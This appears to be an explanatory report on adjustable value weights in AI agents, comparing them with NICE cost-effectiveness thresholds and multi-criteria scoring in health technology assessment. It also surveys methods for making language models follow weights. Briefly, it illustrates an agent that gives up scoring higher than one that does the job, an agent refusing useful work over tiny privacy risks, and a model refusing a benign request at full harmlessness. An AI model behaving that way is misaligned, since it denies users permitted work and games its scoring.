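# Adjustable Value Weights in AI Agents: Lessons from Health Technology Assessment

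## Adjustable value settings in AI, and the health-care practice they resemble

AI agents are programs that run on a language model and take actions on a person's behalf. A simple example is a scheduling assistant, which reads its user's calendar, exchanges messages with other people's assistants and books meetings. It often cannot serve everything its user cares about. Explaining why Tuesday afternoon is impossible may settle the matter quickly, but it could reveal a hospital appointment or a colleague's disciplinary hearing. Withholding the reason protects the user's and the colleague's privacy, but the group may then choose a slot that forces somebody to move something important. A value setting is any control that changes how an AI system trades off such competing values, whether it is a number, a slider, a preset or a written instruction. Health systems face similar tradeoffs when they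 decide which treatments to pay for, and for decades some of them have used explicit numbers to do it. Their record is evidence of what such numbers do well and how they go wrong.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests seven language models on the scheduling problem. Five assistants, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, must schedule five meetings one after another, each with three participants. Moving an existing commitment carries a penalty, and in half of the tasks the penalty is larger for some commitments than for others. The test measures how many meetings are booked, how much more disruption the assistants cause than a perfect scheduler would, and how much privacy is lost. Privacy loss is counted in slots, based on how far the other assistants' beliefs about a calendar shift towards the truth.

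In the tasks with unequal costs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini revealed 4.6 slots' worth of information, against 15.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it caused about four times as much avoidable disruption. It mentioned its own costs or constraints less often than other models (6.3% against 29.2%), so its partners could not share the burden fairly. Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least information and also caused the least avoidable disruption, although it booked slightly fewer meetings than most. Some of the apparent tradeoff between protecting information and avoiding disruption is therefore due to lack of skill, and a value setting can only control the tradeoff that remains once the agent is competent.

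### Three places to fix the tradeoff

The developer, the company that trains the model, has the first chance to influence how readily it shares information. Training rewards some responses over others, which makes the model more or less inclined to share. Zou and colleagues gave their assistants the same instruction template, yet leakage varied more than fourfold between models, so much of that difference presumably comes from training.

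The deployer, the organisation that builds a service on the model, can then fix the tradeoff in configuration. It usually does this in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation starts. The template in the scheduling test is a value setting written in prose, with no numbers. Under its rules, assistants may not share details of a commitment with people outside it or reveal their cost figures, and they must describe difficulty only in words. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users see system prompts, argues that such prompts inevitably encode value judgements and should state their tradeoffs openly, including who bears the burdens.

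Some designs let the user set the tradeoff at run time. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, built a prototype travel agent that must search for flights, hold a hotel room, buy a non-refundable ticket and send passport details to the airline. For each type of action, the user decides whether the agent may act alone or must ask first, and the agent must ask if the user has expressed no preference. Other designs offer graded controls. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) gave people 19 sliders, one per value, to reorder a social media feed. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of AI advice for autistic users, proposes a parameter that would move advice between safety and the pursuit of new, possibly challenging opportunities. It also warns that the control could shift the burden onto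 people who may not know what kind of help they want when they ask for it.

Each party can adjust only the settings that earlier parties left adjustable. If an app has no privacy control, its users must accept the choices made by the deployer and, before that, the developer. Even when a control exists, its default can be unclear. Kochar and colleagues found that, across 30 AI products, companies documented the default state of only 40% of the privacy-related settings and actions.

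### The proposal to use a number

The proposal is to state the tradeoff as a weight, a number that sets how much a gain on one value counts against a gain on another, given the scale on which each is measured. The scheduling test includes an example. For comparison with the language models, Zou and colleagues ran several conventional scheduling protocols, one of which applies a privacy penalty to every slot it offers. The size of that penalty is a weight, and together with the number of slots in each offer, it determines how much the protocol discloses. In the tasks with equal costs, a version tuned for privacy leaked nothing and booked 46% of the meetings, while a version tuned for the group's welfare booked all of them and leaked about 25 slots' worth. Leakage was counted differently for the language models.

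That protocol's trade-off is easy to see, but that does not make it a good one. A different protocol, in which every participant sends a full list of costs to one organiser, also booked every meeting and leaked half as much.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) study a method for training a family of language models, each with a known weighting between two objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so that people can pick the compromise that suits their situation. They want to offer this choice because people weight the same objectives differently. A developer who trains one model on an averaged preference has favored some objectives over others without saying so.

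Another argument is openness, which Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) discuss at length in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Engineers commonly combine everything that matters into one reward score, watch what the agent does, adjust the score and try again. They therefore have to guess at other people's preferences, such as those of a government that must balance irrigation against flood risk when it runs a reservoir. A single score also makes the agent's behaviour harder to explain. If a robot smashes a vase, the score shows only that swerving would have rated 3.451 lower. Separate objectives could show that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute that estimate, or accept it and dispute the priority given to the dog's safety.

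Hayes and colleagues would rather show decision makers the possible outcomes and let them choose among those than have them type in a weight. They point out that doubling the weight on power output need not double the power, and that some preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum.

The remaining argument is that an agent that applies the same weight to every request should treat similar cases consistently. A vague instruction to "respect privacy where possible" can hardly guarantee this.

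### Three ways a number can fail

A value setting is incoherent when no single ranking of the options fits it. This can happen because the person's stated weights contradict each other or because the agent's choices do not follow them. For example, no set of weights can fit a user's answers if they imply that hiding a medical appointment matters more than an hour's delay, that an hour's delay matters more than £20, and that £20 matters more than hiding the appointment.

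A setting is manipulable when someone can shift the result in their favour by influencing the number or its inputs, without doing any better on the values the number represents. For example, if the assistant measures privacy loss by counting messages, another firm's assistant can ask for a whole week's diary in one message, and the reply will count as one small disclosure.

A setting lacks legitimacy when the people it affects have no good reason to accept the authority of whoever chose it or the way they made the choice. For example, an employer might tell its assistants to put speed far ahead of privacy without giving a say to the clients whose diaries leak as a result.

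Each of these failures can occur without the others. The user with the circular answers is honest and has the right to decide about their own calendar. The assistant that counts messages may be following a consistent weight that everyone agreed to. The clients would still have grounds for complaint even if the employer's setting were consistent and impossible to cheat.

### How health systems put a price on health

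Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal appraisal of whether a health system should pay for a treatment, a test or a device. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out these appraisals for the National Health Service (NHS). Its committees hear from manufacturers, clinicians and patients. When NICE recommends a medicine in one of these appraisals, the NHS must fund it for eligible patients, normally within three months. NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year.

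A committee needs a common unit to compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement, and it uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY equals one year in full health or a longer time in worse health. Patients describe their health in a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers then use surveys of how people compare health states to convert the answers into a value between 0 (as bad as being dead) and 1 (full health). Five years at a value of 0.5 make 2.5 QALYs. The QALY already contains weights, because the conversion sets how much pain counts relative to immobility.

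NICE illustrates the QALY with an example. A new treatment costs £10,000 more than current care and raises a patient's quality-of-life score from 0.5 to 1 for one year. The patient gains half a QALY, so the extra cost is £20,000 per QALY gained. Economists call this the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio.

The committee compares the ratio with a cost-effectiveness threshold, the most the health system will normally pay for one additional QALY. In 2026 NICE's range rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. Below £25,000, the committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate. As the ratio rises through the range, the committee must address uncertainty, benefits that the QALY misses and health inequalities in its reasoning. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case to recommend the treatment. Every QALY counts the same by default, with exceptions such as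 extra weight for severe conditions.

The threshold exists because of opportunity cost, the health lost elsewhere when money goes to a new treatment. The NHS budget is fixed, so £10,000 spent on one patient is unavailable for other care. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, put the cost of producing a QALY with existing NHS spending at about £13,000. At that rate, the £10,000 in NICE's example would have bought about 0.77 QALYs elsewhere. The treatment gains only 0.5, so although it passes the threshold easily, approving it leaves the population about 0.27 QALYs worse off. The result depends on the estimated cost of a QALY. If existing spending produced one for every £25,000, the same £10,000 would displace 0.4 QALYs and the treatment would produce a net gain of 0.1.

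Both the size of that number and who should set it are in dispute. The estimate comes from research on spending in 2008/09. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* reports that this research found 773 QALYs for every £10 million, or £12,936 per QALY. The UK health department uses £15,000 in its impact assessments. NICE agrees in its manual that the threshold should be based on opportunity cost, but it lacks complete information on what competing programmes cost and achieve. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object that the original range was not based on such evidence, and that the government raised it under pressure from the United States and drug companies during trade negotiations. NICE holds that in a tax-funded service the elected government should settle the overall level of spending.

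Some health systems and researchers put numbers on more than cost and QALYs. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) scores options on several criteria and combines or compares the scores openly. In its common quantitative form, analysts score each treatment on each criterion, say from 0 to 100, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add up the results. A committee should then discuss the ranking. *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies* (Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues, 2019) reviews 36 MCDA studies and concludes that explicit criteria and weights improve consistency and transparency, but it finds many problems in practice. Only 10 of the 35 quantitative studies reported any discussion of the ranking. In a South Korean exercise on cancer drugs, clinical benefit carried 22% of the weight, so a drug with no clinical benefit could in principle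 have scored 78 out of 100. MCDA is also poor at accounting for opportunity cost, because people who set weights rarely know what else the money could buy. Most participants at a NICE workshop in 2012 advised against weights for criteria beyond cost-effectiveness and preferred flexible deliberation.

### How far the comparison holds

A threshold and an agent's privacy weight are most alike in function. Both are used to rank goods that have no natural common unit, both carry over from one case to the next, and both can disadvantage people who take no part in the decision, such as the patient whose clinic loses money or the colleague whose diary is leaked. They are less alike in how they relate to money and time. The NHS has one public budget, so in principle every pound has a measurable alternative use and one body can set one range for everybody. AI services are many and mostly private, so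 two deployers can choose opposite weights without drawing on a shared budget, and an unhappy user can switch to a rival, although the affected colleague cannot. NICE's committees publish drafts, consult and explain their decisions, and its standard threshold went 26 years without a change, whereas a change to an agent's slider can take effect on the next message. Health committees can also depart from the threshold when it gives an absurd answer, but an agent has no such safeguard unless somebody builds one. What NICE has learned about the meaning of a number therefore transfers more readily to AI than its experience of using one safely.

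## What a numeric weight says and what it assumes

NICE's threshold is an exchange rate between money and health. An agent that balances several values needs a rate for each of them, and the usual way to combine them is the additive model. Every option gets a score on every criterion, typically from 0 for the worst outcome on the scale to 1 for the best. The total is the same weighted sum that MCDA commonly uses:

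total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + ...

The option with the highest weighted sum ranks first. Thokala (2011), in *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Technology Assessment*, noted that most proposals for multi-criteria scoring in HTA used this method, and warned that readers might think it was the only one. Little had changed by the time Oliveira, Mataloto and Kanavos (2019), in *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment*, reviewed 46 models for comparing treatments. Only one of the studies reported a different kind of formula. Much of the weighted sum's appeal is that it is easy to compute and check.

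In the additive model, a weight is an exchange rate between the units of two scales, though people tend to read it as a measure of importance. Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues (2018), in *The use of MCDA in HTA*, give an example with two scales. A drug's response rate runs from 10% to 90% and has a weight of 0.5, while the yearly risk of a serious side effect runs from 50% down to 0% and has a weight of 0.25. These weights mean that raising the response rate from 10% to 90% is worth twice as much as cutting the risk from 50% to 0%. They do not mean that response matters twice as much as safety. The response scale covers 80 percentage points and the safety scale covers 50, so response counts only 1.25 times as much per point.

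### The scale can change the winner

Suppose a company's agent can do a job in two ways. Option A saves 8 hours of staff time and exposes 40 customer records to an outside contractor. Option B saves 4 hours and exposes 10 records. The company gives time and privacy equal weights of 0.5. Time saved is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 hours, so A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.4. To score privacy, the designer must also decide how many exposed records count as the worst case.

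| | Hours score | Records score, worst case 100 | Total | Records score, worst case 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.70** | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Option B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.8 | **0.60** |

A wins on one scale and B wins on the other, although the company's weights are the same. When the worst case is 100 records, equal weights trade 10 hours against 100 records, so an hour is worth 10 records. When the worst case is 50, an hour is worth only 5. Choosing A over B gains 4 hours and exposes 30 more records, or 7.5 records per hour, which is acceptable at the first rate but not at the second. Neither scale is wrong, but a user who sees a slider set halfway between "speed" and "privacy" cannot tell which trade the agent will make.

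Marsh and colleagues report that half of the MCDA studies that described their weighting method had ignored the range of outcomes. One example used EVIDEM, a well-known set of criteria for judging treatments. Participants rated the importance of a "major improvement in efficacy" without being told how large it was, and they saw the details of the treatments only after giving their weights. They gave "type of medical service", which separates a cure from symptom relief, slightly less weight (0.067) than safety (0.070). Taken literally, these weights imply that participants would reject a cure in favour of symptom relief that was much safer. Marsh and colleagues doubt that anyone meant this, but they could not be sure without knowing how severe the disease and the side effects were.

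Swing weighting fixes the problem by including each criterion's range in the question. The designer states the worst and best outcome on each criterion and asks people to imagine an option that is worst on all of them. They pick the criterion they would most like to move from worst to best, and that move, or swing, gets 100 points. They then rate every other swing against it, and the designer divides each swing's points by the total to get its weight.

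Suppose the company judges that going from 100 exposed records to none is worth twice as much as saving 10 hours. The points are 100 and 50, so privacy gets a weight of two thirds and time gets one third. B wins 0.73 to 0.67. If the designer instead sets the worst case at 50 records, the privacy swing is half as large, and a consistent company will rate it equal to the 10 hours. The weights become equal and B wins 0.60 to 0.50. The decision stays the same, and an hour is worth 5 records in both cases.

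This works only if people adjust their answers to the range, and survey evidence on unstable weights gives reason to doubt that they do. Oliveira and colleagues list swing weighting among the tasks that participants found difficult. Only 9 of their 46 models used the numerical form of swing weighting, while 12 used the analytic hierarchy process, a method based on pairwise comparisons that researchers have also applied to organ allocation.

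The designer also has to know the range of outcomes in advance. Marsh and colleagues point out that this is hard in a general scoring system for treatments still in development. The designer must either set a range that covers every possible outcome or give up using the same weights for all cases. The designer of a general-purpose agent has the same problem. If the agent's privacy scale stops at 100 records, a leak of 100,000 scores no worse than a leak of 100.

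### What adding the scores assumes

Even with well-made scales, the additive model requires preferential independence, which means that the weight on one criterion must not depend on how an option performs on the others. Health gain and severity of disease break this condition, because treating a severe disease has no value if the treatment does nothing. Yet over 40% of the MCDA studies on reimbursement or coverage added the two together, according to Marsh and colleagues. The South Korean exercise on cancer drugs had this flaw. The flaw was worse in the EVIDEM example, where efficacy had a weight of only 0.086, so a placebo with top marks on everything else could score 0.914 out of 1. Alec Morton, a decision analyst, has proposed two checks for such models. A model passes the "treacle test" if a completely ineffective treatment cannot win, and the "smallpox test" if a treatment for a disease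 that nobody has cannot win.

An AI agent can fail the treacle test too. Suppose a company gives correctness a weight of 0.4, and speed and privacy 0.3 each. An agent that gives up at once scores 0 for correctness and 1 for both speed and privacy, a total of 0.60. An agent that does the job properly scores 1 for correctness, but if it scores 0.3 for both speed and privacy, its total is 0.58. The company would never prefer the agent that gave up, because speed is worthless when the job is not done.

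The criteria must also not overlap, or the model counts the same thing twice. Many health studies scored cost-effectiveness as a separate criterion from cost and effectiveness, although it combines the two. Double counting can reverse the choice between options A and B. On the 100-record scale, A wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Suppose the designer adds "number of customers affected" as a third criterion. If each record belongs to a different customer and all three weights are equal, B wins by 0.73 to 0.67. Privacy now carries two thirds of the weight instead of half, although the company never decided to raise it. Marsh and colleagues advise redefining or removing one of the overlapping criteria. Where that is impossible, analysts can run the model with one overlapping criterion at a time and compare the results.

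Finally, the additive model is compensatory, so a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for any loss on another within the scale. An option C that saves 10 hours and exposes 50 records scores 0.75 on the 100-record scale and beats both A and B. Each extra hour saved offsets the exposure of 10 more records, whatever they contain. Thokala shows the same effect with two invented drugs. Drug A does worse on cost-effectiveness, which carries 8 of the 17 points of weight, but scores higher overall, 12.95 to 12.73, because it does much better on innovation and slightly better on the other three criteria. That result is reasonable if people would accept the trade, but mistaken if they consider some level of loss unacceptable, such as a rate of side effects above which no doctor should prescribe the drug.

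### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose a scheduling assistant can answer a request in three ways. Sending the full diary scores 1 for speed and 0 for privacy. Saying nothing scores 0 for speed and 1 for privacy. Listing only the free half-days scores 0.4 on both. If the weight on speed is *w* and the weight on privacy is 1 − *w*, the totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the half-day list never has the highest total. As the user raises *w*, the assistant switches from saying nothing to sending the full diary at 0.5.

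No other option beats the half-day list on both criteria, so many users could sensibly prefer it. But no speed weight would select it, because it lies below the straight line between the two extremes on a graph of the options. A compromise that scored 0.6 on both criteria would lie above the line and have the highest weighted score for any speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Hayes and colleagues point out that a weighted sum cannot express some preferences, and a preference for the half-day list is a simple example.

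If the assistant answers many similar requests, alternating between the extremes averages 0.5 on both criteria, compared with 0.4 for the compromise. This is a reason to reject the compromise if only the averages matter. The argument is weak for privacy, because staying silent on a later request does not undo an earlier leak.

The designer can change the scores so that the compromise wins at some weights. If the first bit of privacy or speed is worth more than the last, a curved scale may fit better than a straight one. Taking square roots, for example, raises 0.4 to 0.63 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the half-day list wins at middling weights. In health research, Oliveira and colleagues found that only 24% of the 46 model studies fully followed good practice in working out such curves.

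Two other rules for combining scores also select the half-day list. If the assistant picks the option whose lowest score is highest, the list wins with 0.4 against 0 and 0. If it multiplies the scores, the list wins with 0.16 against 0 and 0. Multiplication also solves the placebo problem, because zero health gain makes the product zero. But the first rule ranks an option that scores 0.41 on both criteria above one that scores 0.4 on one and a perfect 1 on the other. Multiplication makes the result depend heavily on where the scale sets zero. On the 50-record scale, an option that exposes 50 records scores zero, however many hours it saves.

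More complex formulas add terms for combinations of criteria, or give weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. With these formulas, speed can count only when the work is correct. But people must answer more and harder questions to set the numbers.

Outranking methods compare options in pairs. In the version that Thokala applies to the two drugs, a drug gets a criterion's full weight if it is at least as good as its rival on that criterion, regardless of the size of its lead. The method can include a veto. Drug A trails drug B by 0.12 on cost-effectiveness, so a veto set at 0.1 stops A from beating B, and B can then win. Thokala used different weights in the two calculations, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the rule, but the veto would block drug A under either set of weights.

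Goal programming sets target levels and looks for the option that comes closest to them, often addressing the most important target first. In Thokala's example, drug A misses the cost-effectiveness target until its price falls from £9.15 to £5. At that price both drugs meet the target, and A is preferred because it comes closer to the targets for equity and patient compliance. The same number can therefore mean a rate of exchange, a block of votes or a penalty for missing a target, depending on the rule, so a weight taken from one rule may make no sense in another.

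### Weights, rankings, thresholds and constraints

Other controls resemble a weight but do different work. The table applies each of them to options A and B.

| Control | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | One hour counts as much as 5 records | B; at 10 records an hour, A |
| Ranking | Privacy comes before time | B, even if it exposed only one record fewer |
| Threshold | Ask the user before exposing more than 20 records | The agent may do B alone but must ask about A |
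| Constraint | Never expose more than 20 records | B, however many hours A saves |

A ranking gives an order without amounts. Read strictly, it lets the smallest difference in privacy outweigh any number of hours, which few people intend when they say that privacy comes first. A designer who reads it less strictly has to supply the missing amounts, and so chooses the weights for the user.

A threshold is a level beyond which an option is treated differently. It may apply to one criterion, as in the table, or to a ratio. NICE's threshold applies to cost per QALY, so it includes an exchange rate between money and QALYs.

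A constraint is a limit that no gain elsewhere can override, and disability law in the United States restricts some uses of the QALY in this way. A very large weight is a poor substitute for a constraint. If protecting one medical record counts as much as saving 1,000 hours, the agent will still expose the record to save 1,001. It may also refuse useful work because of a small risk to one record, since a 1% chance of exposure would count as much as losing 10 hours.

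### How weighted scoring fared in health care

Baltussen and colleagues distinguish three types of MCDA. In qualitative MCDA, a committee discusses a table of how each treatment performs on every criterion and reaches a judgement without weights. Quantitative MCDA applies a formula, usually the additive model. MCDA with decision rules applies a simple rule to a few criteria and leaves the rest to discussion. The National Health Care Institute in the Netherlands, for example, set a limit of €20,000 per QALY for mild conditions, €50,000 for severe ones and €80,000 for very severe ones.

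The Dutch rule passes the treacle test because severity changes how much the health system will pay for a QALY, so a drug that produces no QALYs gets no credit for treating a severe disease. NICE's severity modifier, which multiplies QALY gains by 1, 1.2 or 1.7, also gives such a drug no credit. An agent's designer could copy this approach by multiplying the penalty for each exposed record by the record's sensitivity, instead of adding sensitivity as a separate criterion.

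Quantitative MCDA studies often break the method's own rules. Baltussen and colleagues found double counting in 25 of 35 quantitative studies. Of all 36 studies, 29 used cost as a criterion, despite the difficulty with opportunity cost. The ranking changed in only 3 of the 10 studies that reported discussing it. In the other 7, participants may have agreed with the formula or simply deferred to it.

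Oliveira and colleagues checked their 46 models against a list of good practices. These are the shares that fully complied on some of the points that matter most for a weight:

| Practice | Studies that fully complied |
|---|---|
| Testing how assumptions and uncertainty affect the result | 46% |
| Tying weights to stated reference points on the scales | 35% |
| Discussing preferential independence | 30% |
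| Discussing overlap and gaps between criteria | 28% |
| Detecting and correcting inconsistent answers | 25% |
| Considering biases and mental burden | 13% |

Some researchers may have made these checks without writing them up. But only five of the studies reported that their results had practical consequences for decisions. Most of this literature describes researchers trying out weights, with much less evidence on what happens when a health system relies on them.

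Some critics think better technique would not be enough. In *Beyond the numbers*, DiStefano and Krubiner (2020) argue that quantitative MCDA works against two of its own aims, better recommendations and transparency, because it can mask complex tradeoffs within and between criteria and people without technical training cannot follow it. The objection has force, since a total of 0.70 may come from scores of 0.8 and 0.6 or from scores of 1 and 0.4, and someone who sees only the total cannot tell whether privacy scored tolerably or badly. DiStefano and Krubiner prefer a mainly qualitative approach centred on discussion, with aids that help a committee consider the health lost elsewhere.

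Defenders of MCDA reply that most of the faults come from how researchers have used it. Baltussen and colleagues argue that a formula helps a committee handle many criteria at once and makes it harder for a forceful member to dominate. Marsh and colleagues would keep MCDA as a fuller measure of benefit, replace the additive formula where criteria interact, and leave costs out of the score. A 2018 commentary, *How can MCDA tools improve priority setting?*, concedes that discussion matters but argues that this is no reason to give up numbers. It recommends four general criteria instead of 10 or 15: the level and distribution of health outcomes, and the level and distribution of other outcomes.

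Discussion can hide tradeoffs as well. Reddy, Walters and Duenas (2019), in *A role for MCDA to navigate the trade-offs*, describe NICE's guideline committees as something of a "black box" because they publish neither the criteria they considered nor the weights implied by their decisions. The paper suggests working backwards from a decision to the weights it would require. In its example, a committee comparing two public health programmes has agreed to weight health and non-health effects equally, but cannot agree how to divide the non-health half between education and equity. Programme B wins only if equity gets at least 80% of that half. If the members find that implausible, they can choose programme A without agreeing on an exact weight.

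The same approach would suit the company choosing between options A and B, where the choice depends on whether an hour is worth more than 7.5 exposed records. A manager who could not state a weight for privacy may find that question easy to answer. Reddy and colleagues are more wary of using one fixed set of weights for every decision, because some criteria may be irrelevant to the case and the committee loses the understanding that comes from building the model.

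A few agencies have tried MCDA on real decisions. Thailand used qualitative MCDA to help choose which treatments its universal health scheme would cover. Colombia's agency tested quantitative MCDA in 2012 and 2013, when it had hundreds of technologies to assess and very little capacity. Baltussen and colleagues cite Colombia as a setting where explicit weights can be useful, but they offer no evidence that the decisions improved.

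It is unclear whether either country still worked this way in 2025–26. Agorastos, Pavi and colleagues searched the literature in January 2026 for *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in Health Technology Assessment* and found 47 MCDA frameworks for judging drugs, 15 of them for rare diseases. The countries they name include Thailand but not Colombia, and their count does not separate frameworks in regular use from designs and pilots. Some frameworks have gone unused for a time. Sánchez-Martínez's *Design of a multiple criteria decision analysis framework* presents a scoring system for a Spanish regional health service that had no formal procedure for buying expensive new technologies, and nobody had applied it to a purchase when the paper was published.

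Several established agencies keep most values out of the formula. An expert meeting at the Dutch institute in 2015 concluded that discussion should always be part of the process. In the United States, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) assesses whether drug prices are reasonable. Its *2023 Value Assessment Framework* gives committees a range of cost-effectiveness figures so that they can consider other benefits and ethical concerns, and warns against "hard wiring" some of these into the results. Pharmaceutical Executive's *ICER's Evolving Value Framework* reports that committees vote on such benefits separately and that the votes do not adjust the final assessment numerically. NICE still combined a cost-effectiveness range with discussion in 2026. Baltussen and colleagues classify this approach as MCDA with decision rules, although it is usually called structured deliberation.

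## Whether an AI model carries out the weight it is given

The calculations above are based on a system that adds up the scores and picks the option with the highest total. Ordinary software can do this, as the scheduling protocol with a fixed privacy penalty does, but a language model usually does not. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a weight affects the text only if training, the prompt or the generation process links the two. Without a reliable link, a model set to 70/30 may behave like one set to 50/50 or 100/0.

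Researchers have tried four main ways to create the link:

| Method | Where the weight acts | What a new weight costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training at a chosen weight | The training formula | Another training run |
| Merging trained models | The average of their parameters | A short calculation |
| Percentages in the prompt | The text the model reads | Nothing, once the model has learned to use them |
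| Weighting during generation | The probability of each token | Nothing, but every answer takes longer |

### Training at a chosen weight

The method that Tsoi and Dönmez study is Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO). It extends a common technique, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request. In each pair, a person or another model has marked one answer as better, for example as more helpful. Training makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. If *d* is the size of that shift, the formula that training tries to minimise is:

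loss = −log σ(β*d*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β limits how far the model may move from its starting point.

MODPO adds a second objective, such as harmlessness. A reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, rates both answers on harmlessness. The more helpful answer's score minus the other answer's score is the margin *m*. If *w* is the weight on helpfulness, the loss becomes:

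loss = −log σ((β*d* − (1 − *w*)*m*) / *w*)

When *w* is 1, the margin drops out and only helpfulness counts. To see what a lower weight does, suppose the comparisons imply that one answer is better by *h* on helpfulness. In the ideal case, training brings the expression inside σ to *h*, which gives:

β*d* = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*m*

This applies the same additive model to the gap between two answers. If the more helpful answer leads by 2 on helpfulness but trails by 3 on harmlessness, a helpfulness weight of 0.8 gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the model shifts towards the more helpful answer. A weight of 0.5 gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model shifts towards the more harmless answer, as it does for any weight below 0.6.

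Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with seven other objectives and trained models at weights from 0.1 to 0.9. A reward model then scored the trained models' answers to 400 prompts against those of the starting model. Length appears twice in the table because the researchers trained for longer answers and, separately, for shorter ones.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Who scored the training data | Answer pairs on which the two objectives disagreed | Weights at which both improved |
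|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 3% | All |
| Coherence | People | 7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 20% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | People | 23% | 0.9 only |
| Shorter answers | People | 77% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19% | None |

Correctness and coherence don't need adjustable weights. Even with 90% of the weight on correctness, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 while correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706, so a slider between the two would make users choose between qualities that improved together. Concision does trade off against helpfulness, with shorter answers at low helpfulness weights and more helpful answers at high ones.

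The scores in the last three rows are misleading, although they too look like tradeoffs. The trained models wrote up to about 970 words per answer, and in the worst cases over 95% of answers repeated a four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez then generated the answers again with the same models and weights but added a control on repetition. The new answers were 59% shorter on average, and scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The experiment cannot show whether the answers had improved or the reward model just penalized repetition. In either case, the repetition control changed how a given weight appeared to work, even though it is not usually thought of as a value setting.

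### Merging trained models

Merging models avoids a separate training run for every weight. The developer trains one model for each objective from the same starting point, then averages their parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses one such method, Rewarded Soups, as a comparison. In Rewarded Soups, each parameter of a 70/30 model is 0.7 times its value in the first model plus 0.3 times its value in the second. A related method keeps the models separate and mixes their predictions for the next token, which requires running all of them throughout the answer.

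A model merged to a 70/30 weighting has not been trained at that weighting, and averaging two models' parameters does not necessarily average their behaviour. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this with helpfulness and harmlessness. They merged the two trained models on either side of a target weight, for example those at 0.6 and 0.8 for a target of 0.7, and compared the result with a model trained at the target. The merged models' scores differed from those of the directly trained models by 1.14 on average, in the scorers' own units, compared with 1.69 when they used the trained model with the nearest weight instead. In five of ten comparisons, the test detected no difference between the merged model and the directly trained one. At a target of 0.9, however, the merged model's helpfulness score was far from that of the directly trained model. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend direct training when the exact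 behaviour at a weight matters.

### Percentages in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model weights is to state them in the prompt. In Lee and colleagues' system, MAESTRO, each request begins with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. During training, the system draws a set of weights for the prompt, the model answers, and reward models score the answer on each objective. The training reward is the sum of those scores, weighted as in the prompt. Over many examples, the model learns to adjust its answers to the percentages.

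When Lee and colleagues drew mostly near-equal practice weights, the model learned a good range of compromises between harmlessness and helpfulness, but its range between humour and helpfulness collapsed. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting its practice towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. Training took about 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102 hours to train separate models for eleven different weights.

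One request in the test was for a list of animals a person could hunt for fun. At 100% helpful, the model listed animals. At 50/50, it listed them and advised checking local laws and licences. At 100% harmless, it refused.

A deployer who types percentages into the prompt of an ordinary model should not expect the same result. Lee and colleagues gave identical prompts to a MAESTRO model and to its starting model, Llama 2 7B, using a pair of objectives that the MAESTRO model had not been trained on. The MAESTRO model's scores covered a range four to five times as wide as those of the starting model, whose answers barely changed. Llama 2 7B dates from 2023 and follows instructions far less well than the assistants of late 2026, so the gap would probably be a different size for them.

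### Weighting during generation

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) developed *MATO*, a method that needs no extra training. Before generating each token, it runs the model several times on the same request: once with no stated preference, once for each objective on its own ("use concise language"), and once with all the objectives and their weights. If a token is more probable under the concise prompt than under the plain one, *MATO* treats it as progress towards concision. The method then multiplies the probabilities from the different prompts, raising each single-objective probability to the power of its weight, so that an objective weighted 0.7 has more influence than one weighted 0.3. A final optimisation step strengthens the combined effect.

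MATO also changes the weights as the answer grows, to help objectives that have fallen behind:

new weight ∝ starting weight × exp(−progress so far / τ)

A larger τ keeps the method closer to the user's weights, and Luo and colleagues set τ to 1. At that setting, if a user chooses 70/30 and the first objective moves one unit ahead of the second, the weights become 46/54, so the objective the user ranked lower now counts more. This suits someone who wants no objective neglected, but not a deployer who has promised a fixed rate of exchange, because the user's weights are only a starting point.

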